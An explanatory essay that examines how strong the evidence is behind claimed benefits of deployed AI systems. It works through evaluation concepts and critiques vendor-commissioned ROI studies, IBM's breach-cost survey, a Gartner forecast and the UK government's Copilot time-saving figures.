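# How good is the evidence that deployed AI systems deliver the benefits claimed for them?

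## What is a benefit claim, and what would show that it is true?

A benefit claim is a statement that an AI system in real use has improved some outcome by a stated amount. Companies that sell AI systems, governments and hospitals that buy them, and researchers who study them all make such claims. The outcomes include road crashes, the cost of security breaches, hours of office work and the quality of medical care.

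Impact evaluation is the field that studies claims of this kind. Economists, doctors and statisticians developed it to separate the effects of a drug, a school programme or a tax change from what would have happened anyway. Researchers have only recently applied it to AI, and the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, noted that few such evaluations existed. Machine-learning researchers have long measured their models, but mostly by scoring them on fixed sets of test questions. Evaluating a model after deployment is, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) puts it, "closer to causal inference".

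### Taking a claim apart

A common kind of benefit claim is "the tool cut incidents by 40%", where the tool might be software that monitors warehouse camera feeds and warns staff of hazards. This claim omits most of what a buyer would need to know.

A claim that "the tool cut incidents" in a warehouse leaves much unspecified. Vendors update their products often, so "the tool" may cover several versions, none of them the one on sale today. The users could be volunteers at two well-run sites, or everybody. An "incident" could be an injury, a near miss or any recorded event, and a tool that makes reporting easier can raise the count even as the warehouse gets safer. "Cut" implies a comparison, which might be with last year, other warehouses or a forecast. To calculate a rate, incidents must be divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could occur, such as hours worked or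 miles driven. Otherwise, a warehouse that halves its shifts will record roughly half as many incidents with no change in safety. The period might be the first three months after launch, when everyone is paying attention, or three years. The claim also omits the licence fee and the time staff spend on false alarms.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a fill-in-the-blank sentence that covers most of this. A well-scoped claim specifies the people and the task, the kind of AI access they had, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the outcome, the counterfactual, the period, and the limits beyond which the result needs more evidence. A claim that does not fit the template probably overreaches. The template has no blank for costs, which anyone deciding whether to buy needs to know. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*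 (2026) similarly says that, for data companies collect from driverless cars and other systems in operation, the claim a measurement supports and the assumptions behind it should be settled before anyone looks at the score.

### The counterfactual, and what can imitate an effect

The comparison is usually the hardest part to get right. Testing the claim requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened over the same period without the AI system. Nobody can observe that, so evaluators look for a substitute, either a group or a period that the system did not affect. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, sets three conditions for using one. There must be enough good data, the comparison group must be comparable, and the effect must be large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation in the data.

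No comparison group is necessary when the outcome would not have changed without the intervention. The *Magenta Book* gives the example of a project that brings water to a village. If households then spend less time fetching water, the project is the reason. Software that types up an hour's recording in a minute is a similar case, at least for the typing itself. Incident counts in warehouses rarely meet this condition.

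A confounder is a factor that affects both who uses the AI system and the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for the system's. If a chain installs the tool first in its newest buildings, which also have wider aisles and better lighting, the tool will get credit for any improvement that the aisles and lighting cause. Before-and-after comparisons have the same problem when other things change over the same period. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists market conditions, season and simultaneous process changes as typical examples.

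Selection effects are distortions that arise because the people, sites or tasks in a study differ from those left out. They overlap with confounding but are broader. A survey of customers who renewed their licences leaves out everyone who gave up on the product. Keen and skilled early adopters tend to inflate the apparent effect of AI. Selection can also hide a benefit. If a chain gives a safety tool to its most dangerous warehouses and then compares them with its safest ones, it may wrongly conclude that the tool does not help.

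Choosing the worst sites creates another problem if the chain then compares them with their own past. Extremely bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, because they are partly due to bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that it is easy to mistake for an effect of the programme when there is no equivalent comparison group. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, tested a programme in Camden, New Jersey, in which nurses and social workers visited patients with very frequent hospital stays. Admissions in the six months before and after enrolment suggested a fall of 38 percentage points. But the researchers had randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to usual care, and admissions among the usual-care patients fell by a similar amount. Within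 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, against 61.7% of the others.

Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the same data and found that greater participation was associated with lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days. Their team included staff of the Camden Coalition, which runs the programme, and patients who take part more may differ in other ways. Still, participation also matters in trials of AI tools, because a trial that compares everyone offered a tool with everyone not offered it measures the effect of the offer. If half the staff never open the tool, and the offer does nothing for them, the average effect on those who do use it is twice the measured effect.

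The last concept is the surrogate outcome, which is something easy to measure that stands in for what matters, such as the number of software flaws found instead of the number of attacks prevented. Medical researchers have the most experience with surrogates. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials, depending on the field and the definition, use one as their main outcome. They warn that surrogates can mislead about benefits and give little information about harms, partly because trials that use them tend to be smaller and shorter.

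Sometimes a surrogate improves while the outcome it stands for gets worse. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the hypothesis that this would reduce sudden deaths. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* treats the result as the classic warning about surrogates.

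### A worked example

The following are invented numbers of incidents for the warehouse example, at the sites with the tool and at a set of similar sites without it.

| | Year before | Year after | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the tool | 50 | 30 | down 10% |
| Sites without the tool | 50 | 38 | none |

The seller's figure comes from the top row alone: (50 − 30) / 50 = 40%. The arithmetic is correct.

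The sites without the tool also improved, though, to 38/50 or 76% of their earlier level. Had the tool sites followed the same path, they would have recorded 50 × 0.76 = 38 incidents. They recorded 30, which is 8 fewer, and 8/38 is about 21%. This is a simple version of difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an outcome moved over time in a group with the system and a group without it. (Someone who subtracts the 24% fall from the 40% fall gets 16 percentage points. Those are the same eight incidents, measured against the old level of 50. Two honest analysts can report different percentages for one result.)

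Exposure also changed, because people at the tool sites worked 10% fewer hours. Even at an unchanged incident rate, they would have had 34.2 incidents (38 × 0.9), and 30 is about 12% below that. This correction is right if hours fell because orders were down. But if the tool itself made some hazardous work unnecessary, dividing by hours removes part of a real benefit, and 21% is closer to the true reduction in injuries. Choosing between the two figures requires finding out why hours fell at the sites.

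That leaves about four incidents, and four incidents could easily be luck. If incidents occur independently, a count with an average of 30 will typically vary by about √30, or 5.5, from year to year with no change in the underlying danger. The fuller calculation takes in the noise in all four counts. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups is

√(1/50 + 1/30 + 1/50 + 1/38) ≈ 0.32,

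which gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, running from a 53% fall to a 63% rise. Incidents that come in clusters would widen it further.

The data are too thin to show whether the tool works, since the interval includes both no effect and a halving of incidents. For the interval around a 12% difference to exclude zero, the chain would need about 22 times as many incidents, or some 1,100 in each group in the first year. The crude 40% figure is statistically significant, with an interval from about 6% to 62%, so incidents at those sites very probably did become less frequent. The test cannot show that the tool was the reason, but a reader could easily take "statistically significant" to mean that it was.

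### Where the figures come from

Much of the evidence for benefit claims comes from the seller's own data, such as product logs or customer records. These can be excellent records of who used the product and what happened, often better than anything an outsider could collect. But without a comparison group they can't show whether the product caused the results, and the seller decides which results to release. Buyers' internal tracking has a similar limit. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes new material in the book's May 2026 edition that separates evaluation from "benefits management", which belongs to project delivery. A project team that records promised savings as they arrive is doing something useful, but it has not necessarily asked what would have happened without the project.

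A commissioned study is research that the seller pays for and another firm carries out. Some calculate a return on investment for a composite organisation, an imaginary customer built from interviews with real ones. Such a study can show what the interviewed customers report and what the return would be if their reports were accurate and typical, but it cannot show that they are typical. An analyst forecast is even further from being evidence that a system delivers a benefit, because it concerns events that have not happened. It is useful only for making assumptions explicit, which requires the analyst to publish them.

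User surveys are good evidence of what users think and how many of them have adopted a product. They are weaker evidence of how much time or money it saves, because self-reported savings are users' own estimates and their answers can be biased. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of participants who overstate their satisfaction with AI to look tech-savvy, or understate their use of it for fear of seeming dependent.

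An observational study compares users with non-users without randomly assigning them to those groups. At its weakest, it shows only that use and good results go together. The evidence can be much stronger when researchers measure the likely confounders, match similar sites or take advantage of a staggered roll-out. How much to trust the result then depends on whether the remaining differences between the groups could explain it, which is partly a matter of judgement.

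A randomised trial randomly assigns which people, sites or tasks use the system, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including factors that nobody measured. AI systems are easier to test this way than most policies, because an organisation can control who has access to software. The UK government's AI guidance lists three options: randomise who gets the system, randomise when they get it, or give everyone access and randomise who receives encouragement or training.

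Trials can understate or overstate a benefit. Staff in the control group may start using a public chatbot, or borrow templates from colleagues who have the tool, which shrinks the measured difference. Novelty can inflate the effect in a short trial. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) stresses that randomisation can show that a system improved the outcome the researchers chose, but not that this outcome represents the benefit in the claim.

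A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. This reduces random error and can show whether effects differ between groups or settings. It cannot correct a flaw that the studies share, and it is still subject to publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than null or unfavourable ones. Publication bias is also a reason for some caution about single studies. According to work cited in the trial guidelines, effects in replications in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half the size of the originals.

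A study can be strong in one respect and weak in another, and the strength does not cancel the weakness. The trial guidelines, for example, call a well-identified effect on a poorly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question". Ranking evidence by its source, with sellers at the bottom and trials and meta-analyses at the top, is therefore a reasonable first guess but fails too often to serve as a rule.

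One hypothetical study of the warehouse tool is a two-week randomised trial that measures how fast 60 workers acknowledge an alert. Another follows 400 warehouses for three years, half with the tool, and compares injuries per hour worked after matching sites on age, size and past record. Random assignment leaves less doubt about whether the groups differed to begin with, but the trial does not measure injuries. The observational comparison is therefore better evidence for a claim about injuries, even though some doubt remains about why certain sites bought the tool.

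### Working, helping and being worth it

People often use a single percentage to answer three different questions, which medicine separated long ago. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, credits the distinction to Archie Cochrane, a British pioneer of clinical epidemiology. Efficacy is whether a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, effectiveness is whether it does so in ordinary practice, and efficiency is its effect relative to the resources it consumes. For AI systems, the corresponding terms are performance in tests, effect in use, and net benefit.

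Comparing tests of AI models to medical efficacy trials makes the evidence for AI look stronger than it is. An efficacy trial, even under ideal conditions, treats real patients and follows what happens to them, whereas a test of a model on stored images or exam questions involves no patients and often no users. Such a test shows what the model can do, which is necessary for a benefit but not sufficient.

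Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. The first introduced the model through a randomised roll-out and records every time a doctor overrides it. The second lets doctors use it when they choose and has no comparison group. Both hospitals know how well the model performs, but only the first can learn whether patients do better because of it. Even there, the effect may come from the model combined with the specialists who catch its errors. If so, the hospital could lose the effect by cutting the specialists.

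Net benefit is what remains after subtracting costs and new harms, compared with what would have happened without the system. Suppose each warehouse incident costs $20,000 and the tool costs $100,000 a year. If the tool prevented 20 incidents, as the 40% figure implies, it saved $400,000, for a net gain of $300,000. If it prevented 8, the net gain was $60,000. If it prevented 4.2, it saved $84,000, and the chain lost $16,000 even though the tool reduced incidents. Some harms are not financial. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes workers who juggled several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of duties and found their days more intense and fragmented. In a study that counted only finished tasks, all of this might appear as a gain.

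Srivastava and Sah distinguish evidence that a system is fit to operate from evidence that it deserves further funding. A system can be shown to be safe without being shown to have any benefit. Both kinds of evidence also become outdated. A trial may no longer describe the product on sale if the vendor has since retrained the system and users have changed how they work.

Another test of value for money in the *Magenta Book* is how the ratio of costs to benefits compares with that of the alternatives. If better lighting would prevent the same four incidents for $30,000, the warehouse chain should probably buy the lighting instead.

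## How do vendors and market researchers produce their figures?

Sellers often provide buyers with a calculation that compares a product's benefits with its costs. One common source of these calculations is Forrester, an American research and advisory firm whose consulting arm produces commissioned studies called Total Economic Impact studies. Each study ends with a return on investment (ROI), which is benefits minus costs, divided by costs.

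Forrester's consultants begin by interviewing the seller's staff and Forrester analysts. They then interview customers whose names the seller has supplied, and design a composite organisation from the answers. Next they build a financial model of the composite, lower the estimated benefits and raise the estimated costs to allow for risk, and write up the result. In 2022 a standard study with four one-hour customer interviews cost $125,000.

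### Forrester's study of itself

*The Value Of Building An Economic Business Case With Forrester* (Forrester, 2022) applies this procedure to Forrester's own product, the Total Economic Impact study. The figures are not about AI, but Forrester published the calculation line by line and uses the same method for AI products. Its consultants interviewed eight people whose companies had bought a study, and built a composite company with $500 million in revenue, 1,000 employees and 200 salespeople.

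The largest benefit is profit from extra sales leads, potential customers who have shown interest, for example by filling in a form to download a document. Forrester assumed that an ordinary marketing document brings in 625 leads, of whom 1% buy, and that a Total Economic Impact study brings in up to 60% more, of whom 2.5% buy. It also assumed that each sale is worth $50,000, a tenth of which is profit.

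| | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads with the study | 1,000 | 875 | 750 |
| Sales with the study (2.5%) | 25 | 21.9 | 18.8 |
| Sales without it (1% of 625) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Extra profit | $93,750 | $78,125 | $62,500 |
| After a 10% cut for risk | $84,375 | $70,313 | $56,250 |

Forrester discounts these amounts, because money later is worth less than money now, and arrives at $177,076. Salespeople's time adds $133,002. With a study to hand, they prepare a customer's business case about a third faster, and Forrester counts half of the saved time as productive. The last $57,864 comes from not having to produce a similar document in-house, and two-thirds of that is an agency fee the company avoids. Benefits therefore come to about $368,000 and costs to about $157,000, most of it Forrester's fee:

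(368 − 157) / 157 ≈ 134%.

The ROI depends heavily on the share of leads who buy rising from 1% to 2.5%. If the study brought in all the extra leads but they bought at the usual 1%, the ROI would be about 40%. It also depends on the number of leads. Forrester describes the composite as gaining 200 leads per campaign, but the model starts from 625. With 200, the ROI would be about 57%. Another error lowers the ROI. Forrester gives its discount rate as 10% a year, but its totals take off 10% for every six months. Correcting this would raise the ROI to about 154%.

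The 2.5% comes from interviews and is compared with results from the clients' other marketing documents, which is a weak counterfactual. Someone who downloads a return-on-investment study is probably closer to buying than someone who downloads a general brochure. A company that has paid $125,000 for a document is also likely to promote it heavily, and Forrester noted that the clients with the best results had promoted theirs with web pages, webinars and email campaigns. Forrester left paid advertising out of the costs, reasoning that companies advertise any major document.

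The risk adjustment lowers the ROI, which would otherwise be about 195%. But it cuts each benefit by a flat 10% or 15% and adds 10% to each cost. The size of the cut isn't based on how wrong the interviewees might be about what caused their sales.

The interviewees were open about why they had paid for a study. One marketing executive's sales staff kept hearing objections to the price and "needed more ammunition". Another company had already estimated its product's financial value and wanted outside confirmation. Some spent up to eight weeks finding customers with a strong before-and-after story for Forrester to interview. Forrester recommends that clients have such customers in mind before the project starts, and perhaps vet them. The selection effect is therefore part of the procedure, and the study describes it plainly.

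### The same method applied to AI

Forrester (2025) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. It interviewed 16 people at 12 organisations, whose names Microsoft had supplied, and surveyed 367 more people through an outside firm. The study's composite organisation has 25,000 employees, 10,000 of whom have Copilot by the third year. Over three years it gains $36.8 million and spends $17.1 million, a return on investment of 116%. The costs look fairly complete, since licences make up only a third of them and the rest covers set-up, management and staff time for training.

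About half of the benefit is working time that users said they saved, nine hours a month each. (The next section looks at whether such savings hold up.) Another $14.8 million is profit from extra business. Forrester assumed that in the first year Copilot increases the composite's sales opportunities by 0.75%, its rate of winning them by 0.5% and its retention of existing customers by 0.25%. These small percentages are worth a lot because the composite's revenue is $6.25 billion, but a company would struggle to detect a 0.25% change in retention in its own records, let alone trace it to an office assistant. Without the extra business, the ROI falls to about 29%.

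Adobe's study is based on less evidence. Forrester (2025) projected the returns on Acrobat AI Assistant, which summarises documents and answers questions about them, from interviews with eight people at six organisations that were still piloting the tool. One of the six had four employees, whereas the composite organisation in Forrester's model has 5,000. The projected ROI runs from 176% to 415%. Even in the lowest case, users save 15% of the time they spend analysing PDFs in the first year and 25% by the third. The tool costs only $4.99 per user per month, and the composite would break even with a little over a third of the savings in that case. But the range does not include a case in which the tool saves little or no time.

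Forrester's studies for other sellers give similar results. Weaver (2026), writing for the AI company WRITER, cites an ROI of 333% for a composite organization based on six customers. Sellers have little reason to publish a study that found a loss, so a run of high figures is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Forrester's safeguards

Forrester has a standard defence, which it prints in each study. The client may comment on drafts, but Forrester keeps editorial control and refuses changes that contradict its findings. The client supplies names but stays out of the interviews. Forrester makes no assumption about what other organisations will gain, and it "strongly advises" readers to put their own estimates into the model. (In the study of itself, where client and consultant were the same firm, this wording has Forrester supplying the names and not participating in the interviews.)

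Editorial control should stop a seller from rewriting a bad result, and publishing the model lets a sceptical reader change the inputs. But editorial control doesn't affect who is interviewed, because it applies only after the interviews. The Copilot survey helps with this problem because an outside firm ran it. However, the survey can't show what would have happened without Copilot, since everyone who took part had used it.

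Forrester's citation rules have a similar gap. Forrester requires sellers to call the work a commissioned study, and forbids them to call it an "analyst report", to describe its results as "proven" or "validated", or to imply that the reader will see the same return. But it also tells sellers to use the past tense, and offers "delivered 568% ROI over three years" as a model, even though the composite is imaginary and nobody received that return. In the study of its own product, Forrester itself listed "third-party validation" among the things its clients gain.

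Resellers do not always follow the rules. Cutec and Tech Hero both advertise a "Forrester analyst report" in material titled *The Total Economic Impact of Microsoft 365 Copilot as used by Nonprofits*. EPC Group's *Microsoft Copilot ROI Calculator for Enterprise* advertises "Forrester-validated Copilot ROI: 353%", which is the top of a modelled range that starts at 132%. Corsica Technologies gives its customers the whole range in *Microsoft 365 Copilot ROI*.

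Forrester's own research is much less favourable to AI than the studies vendors commission from it. In October 2025 Forrester (2025) warned of a widening gap between "inflated vendor promises" and the value companies receive. According to its *Predictions 2026*, only 15% of AI decision-makers reported that AI had raised their organisation's EBITDA, a measure of operating profit, in the previous 12 months. The commissioned studies could still be right, because even in its best year the Copilot composite would add only about 4% to its profits after costs, which real executives might not notice or might credit to something else. But Forrester's survey is probably the better guide to what an ordinary buyer can expect to see in the accounts, because it covers AI decision-makers generally, while the commissioned studies draw mostly on customers that sellers picked.

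### IBM's comparison of breached companies

A survey of several hundred companies avoids the problem of relying on a handful of chosen customers. The best-known one in security is the annual Cost of a Data Breach report. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the interviews, and IBM pays for the work and analyses the results. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. It reports that those that used AI and automation extensively in security had costs $1.93 million lower than those that used none. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, notes that they also identified and contained breaches 65 days sooner.

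IBM presents this gap as an effect of using AI. Its press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), says that companies that used AI "cut breach costs". IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes AI as "delivering" the savings, on a page that also promotes IBM's security products.

The costs of data breaches are estimates by people at the breached companies. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations with executives, finance staff, security specialists and others. Interviewees estimate the costs of detecting the breach, notifying those affected, responding afterwards and losing business. They mark each estimate on a number line, which protects confidentiality and gets more people to answer. The researchers extrapolate the value of lost customers. They leave out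 very small and very large breaches, and the breaches included in 2025 ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records.

The AI comparison for 2025 was almost the same as for 2026. Companies with no security AI had an average cost of $5.52 million, which was $1.90 million more than the $3.62 million for extensive users. If every company counts equally, the overall average of $4.44 million implies an average of about $4.3 million for the 40% of companies in between. The relevant gap for a company that already uses some AI and is considering more is therefore about $0.7 million, even if AI caused all of it.

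There is good reason to doubt that security AI caused the whole $1.90 million difference in average breach costs between companies with and without it. IBM reports several other gaps of the same kind for 2025. Costs were $1.57 million lower at companies with little or no shortage of security skills than at companies with a severe shortage. The difference was $1.13 million for companies that build security checks into software development and $0.92 million for those that make heavy use of security analytics. Together with the AI gap, these add up to $5.52 million, the average cost of a breach at a company without security AI. If all four gaps were separate savings, a breach would cost nothing at a company with all four advantages. Presumably many of the same well-run companies are in all the favourable groups, so the AI figure includes part of the effect of their staff and procedures.

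The difference in speed probably can't explain the whole gap either. According to Underhill, breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average in 2026, and shorter ones cost $4.32 million. That difference of $1.33 million is smaller than the AI gap, even though the two groups almost certainly differed by more than 65 days in average length.

Confounding could also hide part of a benefit. The average American breach cost $11.5 million in 2026, against $4.99 million worldwide. If American companies make up 11% of the sample, as they did in 2025, then every ten percentage points more of them in a group raises its average by about $0.7 million. If they also use security AI more than companies elsewhere, the raw gap understates what AI saves. The same is true if large companies use more AI and have costlier breaches. An analyst with the underlying data could adjust for country,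 size and industry, but IBM acknowledges that it omitted variables from its analyses and cannot tell how much they would explain. It also warns that its sample is not scientific, so margins of error do not apply, and that the sample probably leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. The 2025 edition credits AI with driving costs down, then calls the result a "correlation" in the next sentence.

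### Why breached companies cannot show prevention

Every organisation in the sample had a breach, so the report can't show how often AI prevents one. This can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose 100 companies without security AI have 20 breaches in a year, ten costing $2 million each and ten costing $8 million each. They lose $100 million in total, an average of $5 million per breach. At 100 similar companies with security AI, the AI prevents the ten $2 million breaches, leaving ten that cost $8 million each, or $80 million in total. A survey of breached companies would find that AI users lost $3 million more per breach, although as a group they lost $20 million less.

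Now suppose that AI prevents no breaches but detects ten extra ones, costing $1 million each, that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The average cost falls to $3.7 million, which looks like a saving, but the recorded total rises to $110 million. Some of the extra money might be well spent if unnoticed breaches also do harm. The size limits can also exclude some of a tool's best results. If AI contains a breach so quickly that only 1,000 records leak, the study doesn't count it.

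The saving of nearly $2 million is per breach, but tools cost money every year, so buyers also need the yearly probability of a breach, which the report does not give. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) recommends the saving as "a concrete figure to put against the cost" of tools and staff. But a company with a 5% chance of such a breach each year would save an average of $96,500 a year, even if AI caused the whole gap.

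### The argument over Ponemon's costs

Critics have questioned Ponemon's method for at least 15 years, starting well before the report covered AI, and mostly over the size of the costs. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2011) objected to the label "activity-based costing", which in accounting means allocating overheads in proportion to each unit's share of an activity, not asking what a breach-related activity cost. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* lists small samples, non-response and extrapolated costs among the weaknesses, and notes that a simple cost-per-record model explained 13% of the variation in breach costs in 2013 and 2% in 2014.

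In 2015 Verizon, which publishes a rival report on breaches, used 191 insurance claims to criticise the Ponemon Institute's averages. The institute's founder, Larry Ponemon, replied that claims include only direct costs and miss companies without insurance (Ponemon Institute, 2015). That is fair, because lost customers are a real cost that may not appear in an insurer's files. He also pointed out that the institute's total cost for a breach fell within Verizon's confidence interval. But in objecting to Verizon's choice of regression, he conceded that the institute's data did not come from a scientific sample.

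Anderson reports in *New Study Casts Doubt on Data Breach Cost Estimates* that Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, analysed a larger dataset than Ponemon's, covering more than 12,000 security incidents from 2005 to 2015. Romanosky put the typical cost to a firm at about $200,000, compared with about $4 million in Ponemon's reports. Ponemon excludes very small breaches and includes lost business, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

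If Ponemon overstates every company's breach costs by the same factor, the percentage saved is unaffected but the dollar savings are too high. The 2025 gap was 34% of the cost at companies without AI, so if a breach at those companies actually cost $200,000, the saving would be about $69,000.

The report is reasonable evidence that extensive users of security AI have cheaper breaches, but poor evidence of how much any company would save by becoming one. In 2025, companies with no security AI took 284 days to identify and contain a breach, those with limited use took 243, and those with extensive use took 204. Security AI may well reduce the cost of breaches, since software that sorts alerts quickly would plausibly shorten them. But the same pattern would appear if better-run companies also happened to buy more AI.

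### Gartner's forecast

At a conference in Sydney in March 2024, Gartner (2024), another research and advisory firm, predicted that companies would have 40% fewer "employee-driven cybersecurity incidents" by 2026 if they combined generative AI with "an integrated platforms-based architecture" in their security behaviour and culture programmes. These programmes try to get staff to act more safely.

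Gartner's published reasoning is that generative AI can write training material tailored to each employee, that such material makes employees more likely to adopt safe habits, and that safer habits lead to fewer incidents. These steps are plausible, but they don't explain why Gartner predicted 40% rather than 10% or 60%. The announcement contains no data, model or earlier trial that the number could have come from. Gartner nevertheless recommended that security leaders use the prediction as a planning assumption in their strategies for the next two years.

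The announcement's opening paragraph already omits the forecast's conditions. It states that adopting generative AI will reduce employee-driven incidents, but doesn't mention the programme or the platform, so a reader who stopped there would credit the AI with whatever the whole package achieved. Further down, a Gartner analyst advises organisations without generative AI to ask their security-training supplier about its plans for the technology, so the forecast also gives them a reason to shop for it.

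With 2026 nearly over, it should be possible to check the prediction, but Gartner did not say what "fewer" is compared with. It could mean fewer than the same companies had in 2024, fewer than other companies have in 2026, or fewer than these companies would have had without the combination. These comparisons could easily give different results. IBM counted 56% more AI-driven attacks in its 2026 report than in the previous one, and if attackers are fooling more employees everywhere, a company could have more incidents than in 2024 and still have 40% fewer than it would have had otherwise.

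A test would need to define an employee-driven incident, count such incidents per employee, and compare similar companies with and without the combination. Ideally, some of the companies would use the same platform and programme without generative AI, so that its effect could be measured separately. IBM's survey can't replace such a test because it covers only companies that had a breach. Underhill reports that human error caused 23% of the breaches in the 2026 edition, but that share would fall if outside attacks increased, even if employees were no more careful than before.

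## Do reported time savings hold up when work is measured?

Users in Forrester's Copilot study reported saving nine hours a month, or about 26 minutes per working day. The UK government got the same daily figure when it surveyed thousands of its own staff in 2025, and ministers presented it as proof that AI was already making the state more productive.

### Where the 26 minutes come from

The figure comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Between October and December 2024, 20,000 staff at 12 government organisations had Copilot licences, and 7,115 of them answered a survey towards the end. Each chose a band for the time Copilot saved them on an average day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts averaged the midpoints of the bands but counted everyone in the top band as saving 60 minutes, which is cautious because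 some may have saved more. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

The Government Digital Service added that 26 minutes a day would come to 13 days over a full working year. This is right for a year of about 225 working days of 7.5 hours each:

26 × 225 = 5,850 minutes = 97.5 hours = 13 days.

The government then multiplied the saving by all 20,000 licence holders and announced that the total was equivalent to the full-time work of 1,130 people. This assumes that the 12,885 people who did not answer saved as much time, on average, as those who did.

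| Assumption about people who did not answer | Average saving per licence holder | Equivalent full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| They saved as much as those who did | 26 minutes a day | 1,130 |
| They were less likely to use Copilot, but users saved the same | about 21 minutes | about 920 |
| They saved nothing | about 9 minutes | about 400 |

The bottom row is too pessimistic, because Microsoft's usage data showed that about 80% of licence holders were active. The middle row uses that 80%, but "active" only meant using Copilot at least once in 30 days. Survey respondents used it much more. Only 2% had never used it, and 39% used it several times a day.

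An average of 26 minutes a day is probably too high for everyone with a licence, judging by daily usage data from one of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade. On an average working day, 30% of its licence holders used Copilot. For all licence holders to average 26 minutes, that day's users would have had to save about 87 minutes each, which is more than the calculation allowed for anyone. If respondents were thinking only of days when they used Copilot, 26 minutes on those days would come to about 8 minutes per licence per working day. Other departments may have used Copilot more, and some of the licence holders who did not use it on a given day were on leave.

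All of these calculations also assume that users know how much time they saved. The Government Digital Service did not time anyone's work and had no comparison group. It warned in the body of its report that self-reported savings "should be considered alongside additional literature on the true value of these metrics", but wrote in the summary, without qualification, that participants "saved an average of 26 minutes a day". The section on the trial's limitations covers the Christmas break, late licences and staff too busy to learn the tool, all of which could have reduced the savings, but it doesn't mention the lack of a comparison group.

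### How ministers and Microsoft presented it

On 2 June 2025, the day the findings came out, ministers told Parliament that people were "saving an average of 26 minutes per day". UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), which records their statement, says the experiment had "a robust methodology" but does not mention that the 26 minutes were users' own estimates. It does report that 17% noticed no clear saving, which is more than most announcements of this kind disclose.

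The UK government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, used the figure to help justify a £45 billion savings programme. In it, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, called AI "a present reality" that was saving civil servants time every day. A note to editors at the bottom says the savings were self-reported, but describes them as "averaged across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals", when only 7,115 had given an estimate.

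The press release also quotes a Department for Work and Pensions work coach, described as "involved in the trial", who had used Copilot to help a self-employed customer promote her small business. According to the department's evaluation, frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres had no access to Copilot during its trial. The coach may have had access some other way, but the story is poor evidence about the people whose time savings were averaged.

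Microsoft republished the announcement almost word for word as *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks*, again with the disclosure in the closing note. In a later article, Microsoft more accurately called the work a "user perception study" in which employees "reported saving" the time. It also said that nine of the 12 departments had kept their licences. This is some evidence that departments found Copilot useful, though they may have based that decision on the same survey.

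### What two departments found

Two of the participating departments published evaluations of their own, and both tried to get past a single question about minutes saved.

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to staff it picked at random. For one week in November 2024, it asked them all to keep a diary of every task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. According to the department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the evaluators then corrected the results by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the user threw away Copilot's output or would not have done the task at all without Copilot.

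| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the average saving for each kind of task by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives a total for the week. The corrections reduced the estimated saving from just under an hour a day to about 24 minutes for each of the 300 people whose diaries the department analysed. More than half of the apparent saving was therefore on outputs that nobody used or on tasks that nobody would have done without Copilot. The correction may be too strict for some of these extra tasks, because a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up can still be useful.

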